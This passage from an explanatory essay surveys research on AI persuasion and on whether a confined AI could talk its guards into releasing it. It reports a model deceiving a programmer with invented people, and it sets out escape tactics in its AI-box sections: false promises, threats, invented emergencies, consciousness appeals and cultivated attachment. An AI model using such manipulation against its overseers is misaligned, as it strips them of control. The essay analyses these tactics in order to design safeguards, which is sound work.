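A model that would never manipulate anyone on its own might still do so for a user, and the reverse is also possible. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, tested the first possibility in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. They told models to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, which ranged from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement to kidnap people for ransom, and recorded only whether the model tried. Even a cautious model, Claude 4 Opus, tried in around 30% of cases on the most harmful topics.

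Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and Google's had become worse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of the most harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when it was set to reason for longer before answering. All of these models now have successors.

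GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of the time when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or to persuade users to undermine human control, for example by giving the AI full access to a computer system. That was an improvement on earlier models, which had almost never refused. Still, the models were much more willing to argue for releasing an AI from restrictions than for violence.

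FAR.AI's tests measure whether a model obeys harmful requests, so a good score is weak evidence of what the model will do on its own initiative. Claude Opus 4.5 did very well on the most harmful topics in February 2026. In July, Mythos 5, from the same company, invented people to deceive a programmer. The models differ, and AISI had turned off some of Mythos 5's filters, but the contrast still suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests may not stop it from choosing harmful methods for a harmless task.

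### Does European law prohibit unintended manipulation?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits two kinds of manipulative AI. The first uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

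The ban can apply to manipulation that nobody intended. It covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior, and according to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers tactics that an AI came up with by itself, but that word does not appear in the rule on exploiting vulnerabilities.

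The requirement of significant harm is a bigger limit. A chatbot that talks a customer out of a refund may not cause enough harm to be banned. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so the ban usually would not cover a confined AI that manipulated its keepers in a laboratory. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to test and fix their systems, but it does not directly restrain an agent that is already deceiving someone.

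### What does this say about a far more capable AI?

Mythos 5's only task was to solve a puzzle, and it began manipulating people when it concluded that a person was in the way. This supports the argument that an AI can manipulate people as a means to an ordinary goal, but it is not evidence that a smarter AI would plan a long campaign against its makers.

The trend as models improve is less clear. In the simulated puzzles, attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and from Claude Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, but nearly disappeared in Anthropic's later models. Those later models' stated reasons for holding back were mostly that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, which is some evidence that the drop reflects their aims rather than a reduced ability to attack. Better training may well have helped. A smarter AI would face fewer practical obstacles, so a model that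 holds back only because of those obstacles would become more dangerous as it improved.

A model that passes every test run may still misbehave many times in wide use. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attempts to deliver harmful code in 300 runs. If its true rate were 1% and each run were independent, it would still get this result about one time in 20, and a million runs would bring about 10,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. Short tests can also miss problems. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behavior of an earlier Anthropic model appeared only after Anthropic's staff had begun using it.

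The cases that come to light are also a biased sample. Demir noticed the harmful code, and AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic. A more capable agent might leave fewer such traces, and the people it manipulated might never report it because they would not know it had happened.

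## How well can AI change what people think and do?

In written conversations lasting about 15 minutes, the best AI models change people's opinions more than champion debaters do. Outside experiments, researchers have measured little effect from AI persuasion. Forecasts of how persuasive a smarter-than-human AI would be depend heavily on which finding the forecaster starts from.

The experiments measure persuasion of every kind, including honest argument, so a large effect does not by itself mean that an AI manipulated anyone.

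### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several AI models, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic instead. Answering the same question twice can shift ratings a little, so the researchers counted only the change beyond the control group's.

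The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to experts. Eighty-seven were the top finishers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions that everyone argued for, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

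| Persuaders | Average change in opinion beyond the control group's | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive individual human, a debater, scored four points below the AI average.

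The humans had some handicaps. They had to persuade strangers in writing, and they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. An experienced negotiator meeting someone face to face, or a friend, might do better.

### Why did the AI win?

The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences in length and speed explained the AI's lead by helping the humans and handicapping the AI.

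Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI, saw how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any moment. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

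The handicapped AI had to keep its messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. These limits cut its effect by 4.2 points, making it about as effective as the coached debaters. The margin of error was less than two points either way.

The researchers think the AI's lead came from how many factual claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The limits also made people rate its arguments as weaker and say they had learned less, but reduced their sense of being understood only about half as much. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

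The coached debaters do not fit this explanation as well. Going by the reported increase, they made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Each of their claims must have been more persuasive on average, or they must also have persuaded people in some other way.

The operators of a confined AI could easily limit the length and speed of its messages. On this evidence, those limits would reduce its persuasiveness to that of a coached champion debater, which is still high.

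### Real money and fading opinions

People can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After each conversation, the participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

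In an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that these sums are too small to be good evidence about ordinary giving. The comparison was fair in one respect, since the AI and the canvassers faced the same limit and people could have kept the money. But giving away 20 pence of an unexpected pound is a much easier decision than signing up for a monthly payment. The result shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when the action costs them very little.

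Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable after four and a half months.

Whether persuasion lasts matters a great deal in an election campaign that starts months before the vote, but much less when an AI is trying to get someone to take a single step that is hard to undo, such as sending a payment or sharing a password.

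### What makes a model more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, compared many ways of making AI more persuasive. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. It later appeared in *Science*.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
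|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.5 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 points |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 points |

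The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in the training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, so this training can matter more than a model's size. Picking the best draft also made a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could do the same, without the restrictions that large companies put on their models.

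Tailoring messages to individuals had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worry about AI exploiting what it knows about them. Some techniques, such as moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

The format also mattered. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

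The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

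The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. Errors may simply become more common when a model has to produce a lot of facts quickly.

### Does truth have an advantage over falsehood?

If people could usually recognize bad arguments, it would be harder for an AI to convince them of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, almost always a false one, and then discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it.

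The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The gap between these two effects was small enough to be chance. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 were somewhat better at promoting the theories than debunking them, while Gemini 3 Pro was better at debunking them. So arguing for the truth did not consistently shift people's average beliefs more than arguing against it.

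The AI was also more effective in other ways when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After hearing the case against the theory, far fewer people were willing to share a post supporting it, and far more were willing to share one opposing it. The case for the theory did not produce a statistically significant rise in supportive posts for any model. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although these posts were hypothetical.

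People's beliefs also recovered when a second AI conversation corrected the false claims immediately afterward, and on average they ended up believing the theory less than at the start. But this works only if somebody notices the deception and knows what to correct.

When GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories, instructions to use only accurate arguments cut its effect on belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it debunked them, its effect went from 12.9 points to 11, a drop small enough to be chance. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't do so, and it often argued against the theory instead. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories even though the researchers had told it to promote them and allowed it to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points as a result.

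But some of the effect remained even when the AI stuck to accurate claims, because it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and omitting their context. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would miss this. The people being persuaded are also poor at detecting false claims. In the debater study, whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

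The participants had picked theories they were unsure about. Someone with firm views or expert knowledge might be much harder to mislead.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All of these experiments paid people to have a conversation on a chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

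For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted in naturally. A second group used the ordinary chatbot. A third group did too, but at the end had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

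On a five-point scale, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.05 points (0.034 standard deviations), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations), about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by about 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about one, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this study.

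The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. The researchers had already added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

The covert chatbot changed views less than an open conversation did, and the rarity of its arguments explains only part of the gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's case at least once by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments over twice as often, but their views didn't change more. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54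 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison slightly favors open persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended. By then, many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.14 standard deviations on those who heard its case. These people were not a random sample, but the figure suggests that some of the covert effect had faded.

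Even though this campaign was restrained, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

### Why is there so little effect outside the laboratory?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that producing persuasive arguments is easier than getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold. AI greatly reduces the cost of producing arguments, but it reduces the cost of reaching people much less. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI could win over a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That would be a useful saving for a campaign, but not a transformative one.

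Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the November 2026 midterm elections in the US. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of the voters replied. Even if each voter who replied had shifted by 13 points, as in the debater study, the average shift among all the voters texted would have been about 0.2 points.

Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because an ad is not a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

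Foreign influence campaigns have not done much better. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns covered five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But those models were much weaker than today's.

Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants have agreed to pay attention, they trust the AI by default, and they probably don't hold their views very strongly. Outside the experiment, people can ignore the message or close the window.

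In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch estimates that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the real world, and notes that occupations built on persuasion have not taken up AI any faster than other office jobs. Software engineers took it up very quickly once it could do much of their work. However, besides winning arguments, Linch's estimate covers building relationships, negotiating and starting political movements, which the experiments did not test.

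One good reply to this skepticism is that experiments may understate what AI can do, because ethics rules stop researchers from letting it lie freely to people who have not agreed to take part. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich broke that norm by secretly posting AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The AI accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor, among others, and did better than about 98% of human users. These readers were not paid survey participants, but they had come to the forum looking for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

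The lack of visible effects is also limited evidence, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to see and AI has been able to outdo experts for only a short time. The eight-week experiment is stronger evidence because it compared randomly assigned groups and could detect very small changes. It suggests that a chatbot cannot easily shift the views of a whole population by slipping in remarks. It didn't test what would happen if an AI concentrated on a few people who had to listen to it.

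### Would a smarter AI be much more persuasive?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future. An AI would qualify if it were clearly better at politics than Bill Clinton, for example, or at diplomacy than the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai, even if it could do nothing like hypnosis.

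Writing faster would not make an AI much more persuasive with any one person. In the debater study, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which lasted about 14 minutes. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading those words takes about eight minutes. An AI that wrote a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the person to read, so to do much better it would have to choose its words better.

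More computing power alone would probably make AI more persuasive only slowly. If each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.6 points, as in the *Science* study, adding ten points would take roughly a two-million-fold increase. That is a crude extrapolation from models available in early 2025. Developers also find better training methods, and the two versions of GPT-4o show how much those can matter. However, some theories of communication hold that there are hard limits to how far people can be persuaded.

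Copies of an AI could talk to millions of people at once, or to the same person every day for years. The eight-week experiment found no sign that the effect built up over time, but it used only brief, occasional mentions. Nobody has tested months of open, skilled persuasion on the same people.

Tailoring arguments to a person has had only a small effect, but the effect might be larger if the AI knew more about them. The models in the *Science* study knew only a few facts, such as someone's age, party and reasons for their view. An AI that had worked with someone for a year would know what they feared, whom they trusted and which arguments had persuaded them before.

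An AI could also choose whom to approach. In the conspiracy study, arguing for a theory rather than against it made a difference of 39 points among the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 points among the least easily moved quarter. An AI that picked its targets might therefore double its effect without arguing any better.

A smarter AI could also persuade people by finding better things to offer them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to show them that something really is in their interest. An AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to. It might then be superhumanly persuasive while being honest, and any skill at manipulation would make it more so. The argument is convincing where interests overlap, but it is weaker when the AI wants something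 that would harm the person, because the truth would then give them a reason to refuse.

Attention, trust and existing convictions are the main obstacles to persuasion that a smarter AI might not easily overcome. People have limited time to give an AI, however clever it is. But this protects the public much more than it protects people whose job is to read what an AI writes.

The effect of trust is harder to predict. In the conspiracy study, people who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. The AI persuaded people more when they knew it was an AI, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind and so argued back less. But if people caught an AI manipulating them, they might stop trusting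 it altogether.

The experiments provide the least evidence about strong convictions. The researchers mostly chose issues on which people could plausibly change their minds, and the conspiracy study excluded both committed believers and committed skeptics. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially favored its position less, so disagreement alone did not protect them. But disagreeing with a policy in a survey is very different from holding a belief that one's friendships, career or religion depends on.

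An AI with wide access might get around these limits by influencing a person's surroundings. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an AI could target someone's allies and social media as well as the person directly. People find it hard to keep a view when everyone they trust has abandoned it. This strategy only works if the AI can reach those other people. Confinement removes most of that access, so it can limit persuasion even though the AI can still talk.

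The limits on human experts' influence are another reason for doubt. Technical advisers often know far more than the politicians they advise and have real influence, but they do not get whatever they want, because politicians can ask a rival expert or refuse. This protection would weaken if AI's advice grew so complicated that nobody could follow it, even with help from other advisers.

An AI could therefore plausibly be clearly better at persuasion than the best humans, particularly with people who talk to it often and depend on its advice. The experiments provide little evidence that it could talk anyone into anything, but it does not need that ability if it can choose whom to talk to or try many times.

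### Google DeepMind's danger threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to the "critical capability levels" that its safety rules are built around (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions.

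According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". This is a higher bar than winning an argument in an experiment, because the change has to be large, repeatable and important. The definition doesn't specify a size, and the evidence could support different answers. A 13-point shift looks substantial immediately after a conversation, but much less so when only two points remain months later.

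Google DeepMind (2026) calls the level exploratory and says it has tested models including Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation. It based the tests on methods from its study comparing Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided cards. Beating cards is a fairly modest achievement, because a model persuades people better in conversation than through written messages. A comparison with skilled humans would be a better measure of how dangerous a model is.

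Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, so its manipulation threshold mainly concerns people who use an AI to influence others. The framework covers misaligned AI separately, where it tracks stealth and situational awareness. An AI trying to manipulate the people overseeing it might need only one of them to give in, and a test that averages the reactions of thousands of strangers is poorly suited to measuring that risk.

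## Could an AI persuade its guards to release it?

An AI could probably persuade a guard to release it if it could keep trying and needed only one person's consent, because the guard would have to refuse every time. People playing a confined AI in role-playing games have persuaded their guards several times, though they have also lost many games. A guard who has grown fond of an AI may take its side without hearing any argument.

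### The AI-box game

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought an AI on a sealed computer would be safe because they could always refuse to let it out. He answered that a smarter-than-human AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". To settle the matter, he offered to play the part of the AI with people who could not imagine letting it out.

The two players exchange typed messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by not releasing the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may be illogical, drop out of character or just keep saying no. The AI's player may lie and decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can announce that the AI has provided one. The rules forbid real bribes and threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking them into typing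 the words doesn't count.

Yudkowsky won his first two games, in March and July 2002, with $10 and $20 at stake. The players keep their conversations secret because, as Yudkowsky explained in an email that July, people who read a transcript would say the argument would not have worked on them. The secrecy prevents people from dismissing the result that way, but it also means they can't check why the gatekeepers gave in.

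Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums and won only the first. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, also lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself. A player called Tuxedage described playing the AI in four games in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, both from 2013. One of the two wins in the first title was as gatekeeper. More recently, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described being certain of winning but giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours.

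| Player in the AI's role | Games | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, for $10 and $20 | 2 | Won both |
| Yudkowsky, for larger sums | 3 | Won 1, lost 2 |
| Corwin | 26 | Won many but not all |
| Tuxedage | 4 | Won 1, lost 3 |
| Ra | 1 | Won |

### How good is this evidence?

The games are very weak evidence of how often a real guard would give in. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample, winning against three of them would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

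The gatekeepers were not a random sample. Yudkowsky at first accepted only people who favored confinement and could not imagine how an AI would persuade them. Tuxedage's last two opponents each paid $300 to play, and people who pay may be unusually curious about what the AI will say. The published games may be unrepresentative too. Some gatekeepers have reported winning, as in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* (2022), but a commenter on Datawitch's post who had won easily suspected that many others never report their wins.

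The gatekeepers also had little reason to hold out, since typing the words released no actual AI. Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, was impressed by the first two results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. Larger stakes may have made gatekeepers more resistant. In the five games that Yudkowsky and Tuxedage are known to have played for substantial sums, the AI won only once. The gatekeeper who lost that game had decided to ignore the money, and later doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

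Other features of the game make it harder for the AI. A human plays its part, usually for only a few hours, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI outright. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes how the AI player got the gatekeeper's side to approve a design for microscopic machines that would spread through the air. The rules did not count this as an escape, but in reality, accepting such a design from an untrustworthy AI could be just as bad as letting it out.

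If the AI player has won even one game honestly, then someone who has firmly resolved to refuse can be persuaded over text. The players could have lied, although an outside reader checked the log of Tuxedage's win and confirmed that it followed the rules. A win does not show that a superintelligence could persuade everyone, or that confinement is useless. At least one person who released Yudkowsky's AI still favors confinement. The gatekeepers' wins are no more conclusive, because their opponents were other humans.

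### What could an AI say to a guard?

The AI might promise to cure a disease or make the guard rich, but nothing would oblige it to keep its word once released. A patient AI would first give correct answers for months. The guard might then stop checking them, as people do with a mechanic who has always been right.

Threats look weaker, because a confined AI can do little harm and making a threat reveals that it is hostile. One strange threat, described on LessWrong, is that the AI will torture millions of conscious copies of the guard unless the guard releases it, which would mean the guard is probably one of them. This would work only on someone who accepted a long chain of assumptions. A more ordinary threat is that the AI will eventually escape and remember who refused to help.

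The AI could also make a moral appeal, saying that it is conscious and that people have locked it up although it has done nothing wrong. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so a guard could not easily disprove that it is conscious. A conscientious guard might find the appeal harder to resist than a selfish one would.

The AI might also claim that there is an emergency. It might report that a deadly virus is spreading, or that a rival laboratory is about to switch on a much worse AI, and say that only it can help. It may then seem to the guard that people will die if she refuses, and she may have to decide before she can check the claim.

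Alexei, one of Tuxedage's paying opponents, found a defense against this. Before the game, the two agreed that the gatekeeper would decide what was true in the story. If the AI said that people were dying while Alexei hesitated, Alexei could reply that nobody in the story was dying. Real guards cannot choose the facts, but their employers can give them news sources that the AI does not control.

### Why might a determined guard give way?

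A guard who resolves to refuse is considering the arguments she can think of, and the AI may find others. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, and the other paying opponent gave less than 1%. Both held out but said they had come close to losing. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. Tuxedage's forecasts were no better, at a 90% chance of winning one game and 85% for the other.

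The guard's power to release the AI is a weakness. If she would refuse no matter what happened, her employers wouldn't need her to make the decision. They let her decide because releasing the AI might sometimes be right, so the AI only has to convince her that this is one of those times.

The gatekeeper's change of mind might also be temporary, but a real AI would already be free by the time she reconsidered. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage's AI, no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over, and described having gone through something like a phase.

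Refusing to engage is a good defense, but a guard who won't listen to the AI can't make much use of it. A commenter on Tuxedage's post, who admitted that their memory was very unreliable, recalled a series of games that seems to be Corwin's. In this account, everyone released the AI except a woman who thought AI research was immoral and at some point refused to discuss it further.

Another commenter, on Datawitch's post, pointed out that prisoners hardly ever talk their way past prison staff. One difference is that a prison officer usually has no authority to free anyone, while in the game one person alone can decide to release the AI.

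### The arithmetic of repeated sessions

Nobody has measured how often real guards would give in, but suppose, for illustration, that each session with the AI carries a 0.5% chance that the guard releases it. Over *n* independent sessions, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 39% after 100 sessions and about 99% after 1,000. Ten guards who each held one session per working day would reach 1,000 sessions in about five months. To keep the total risk over 1,000 sessions to 1%, the risk per session would have to be about one in 100,000.

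The sessions may not be independent. If one person in 200 would always give in and the rest never would, a single permanent guard would have a 0.5% chance of ever giving in, however long she served. A rota of 100 guards would have a 39% chance of including at least one who would give in.

The total risk also falls sharply if a failed attempt can end the sessions. Suppose the AI tries in every session, with a 0.5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting it shut down for good. Even with unlimited sessions, its chance of ever getting out is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1), or about 5%. If half of its failures lead to shutdown, the chance is about 1%. Getting guards to report attempts, and acting on the reports, could matter as much as teaching guards to resist. The risk of shutdown would also give the AI a reason to wait until it had a better chance of success.

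### Would several guards, delays or hidden reviewers help?

A second guard adds less protection if the same argument can persuade both. Two guards who each give in 5% of the time will both give in during only 0.25% of sessions if their lapses are independent. But suppose that in 4% of sessions the AI finds an argument that would persuade anybody, and that the guards' other lapses are independent and just frequent enough to keep each guard's rate at 5%. Both guards then give in about 4% of the time, which is about 16 times as often.

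| Guards who must all agree | Independent guards: one session | Independent guards: 1,000 sessions | Guards the same argument can move: one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Almost 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 92% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 4% |

Five guards make even 1,000 sessions fairly safe if the guards are independent, but if one argument can persuade them all, adding guards after the second achieves almost nothing. It is therefore better to choose guards who differ in background and temperament, and to have them decide separately. A guard the AI has persuaded may persuade her colleagues, who trust her more than they trust the AI.

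It must also be impossible, not just forbidden, to release the AI without everyone's consent. If either of two guards could release it alone, the risk per session would rise to nearly 10%. The AI could then tell each guard that the other was about to give in and that it would reward whoever acted first. Yudkowsky suggested that others test a committee whose members could each release the AI but were permitted to do so only if they all agreed.

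Delays help most against appeals that depend on the guard's mood. SoundLogic's second thoughts suggest that a compulsory week away from the AI would sometimes reverse a decision. The game doesn't test this, because a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think must act as if the week has already passed and keep talking. A delay is less useful if the guard has come to believe something false that she cannot check. An AI would also try to cut the delay short by inventing an emergency, so the operators would have to decide in advance that no emergency could shorten it.

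A hidden reviewer is someone who must approve a release without the AI knowing about them or being able to address them. The AI cannot befriend this person or tailor its appeal to them. A clever AI might guess that reviewers exist, but it would still know nothing about them. However, if the reviewer reads the whole conversation, an argument that persuaded the guard may persuade the reviewer too. The reviewer would be more independent if they saw only the request and whatever evidence people had confirmed without the AI's help. An outsider can help prevent harm, as in July 2026, when a student's warning helped a software maintainer refuse an AI agent's harmful code.

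### Attachment needs no argument

All these precautions are designed for an AI that has to change a guard's mind, but a guard who has come to like the AI may already want to help it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran two trials to study how such feelings develop (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and took a personal interest in people. In the larger trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

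People who talked to the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness, on a 100-point scale, when the conversations ended. Sadness rose over the month with every version, but faster with the warm ones. People at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but that gap shrank to 4 points. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

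A month with a warm version also made people 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, although most still didn't believe it. A single session didn't have this effect. Daily contact with a friendly AI could therefore make a guard more receptive to the claim that she was imprisoning an innocent being, even before the AI argued for it.

These effects are modest, and Kirk and colleagues did not test whether people who grew attached to the AI would break a rule for it. But participants spent at most ten minutes a day with a fairly weak model, while a guard might spend whole shifts with a much stronger one.

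The trial also suggests that operators could make a confined AI formal as a precaution without losing much, since people found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and grew to like them more over the month. Wiping the AI's memory between sessions, which Armstrong recommended for other reasons, would probably do less to prevent attachment, because whether the model remembered earlier conversations made little difference to most of the results. Rotating the guards would limit the time each one had to grow fond of the AI, but it would also give the AI more people to try to persuade, which is another reason to require several people's consent to its release.

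### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

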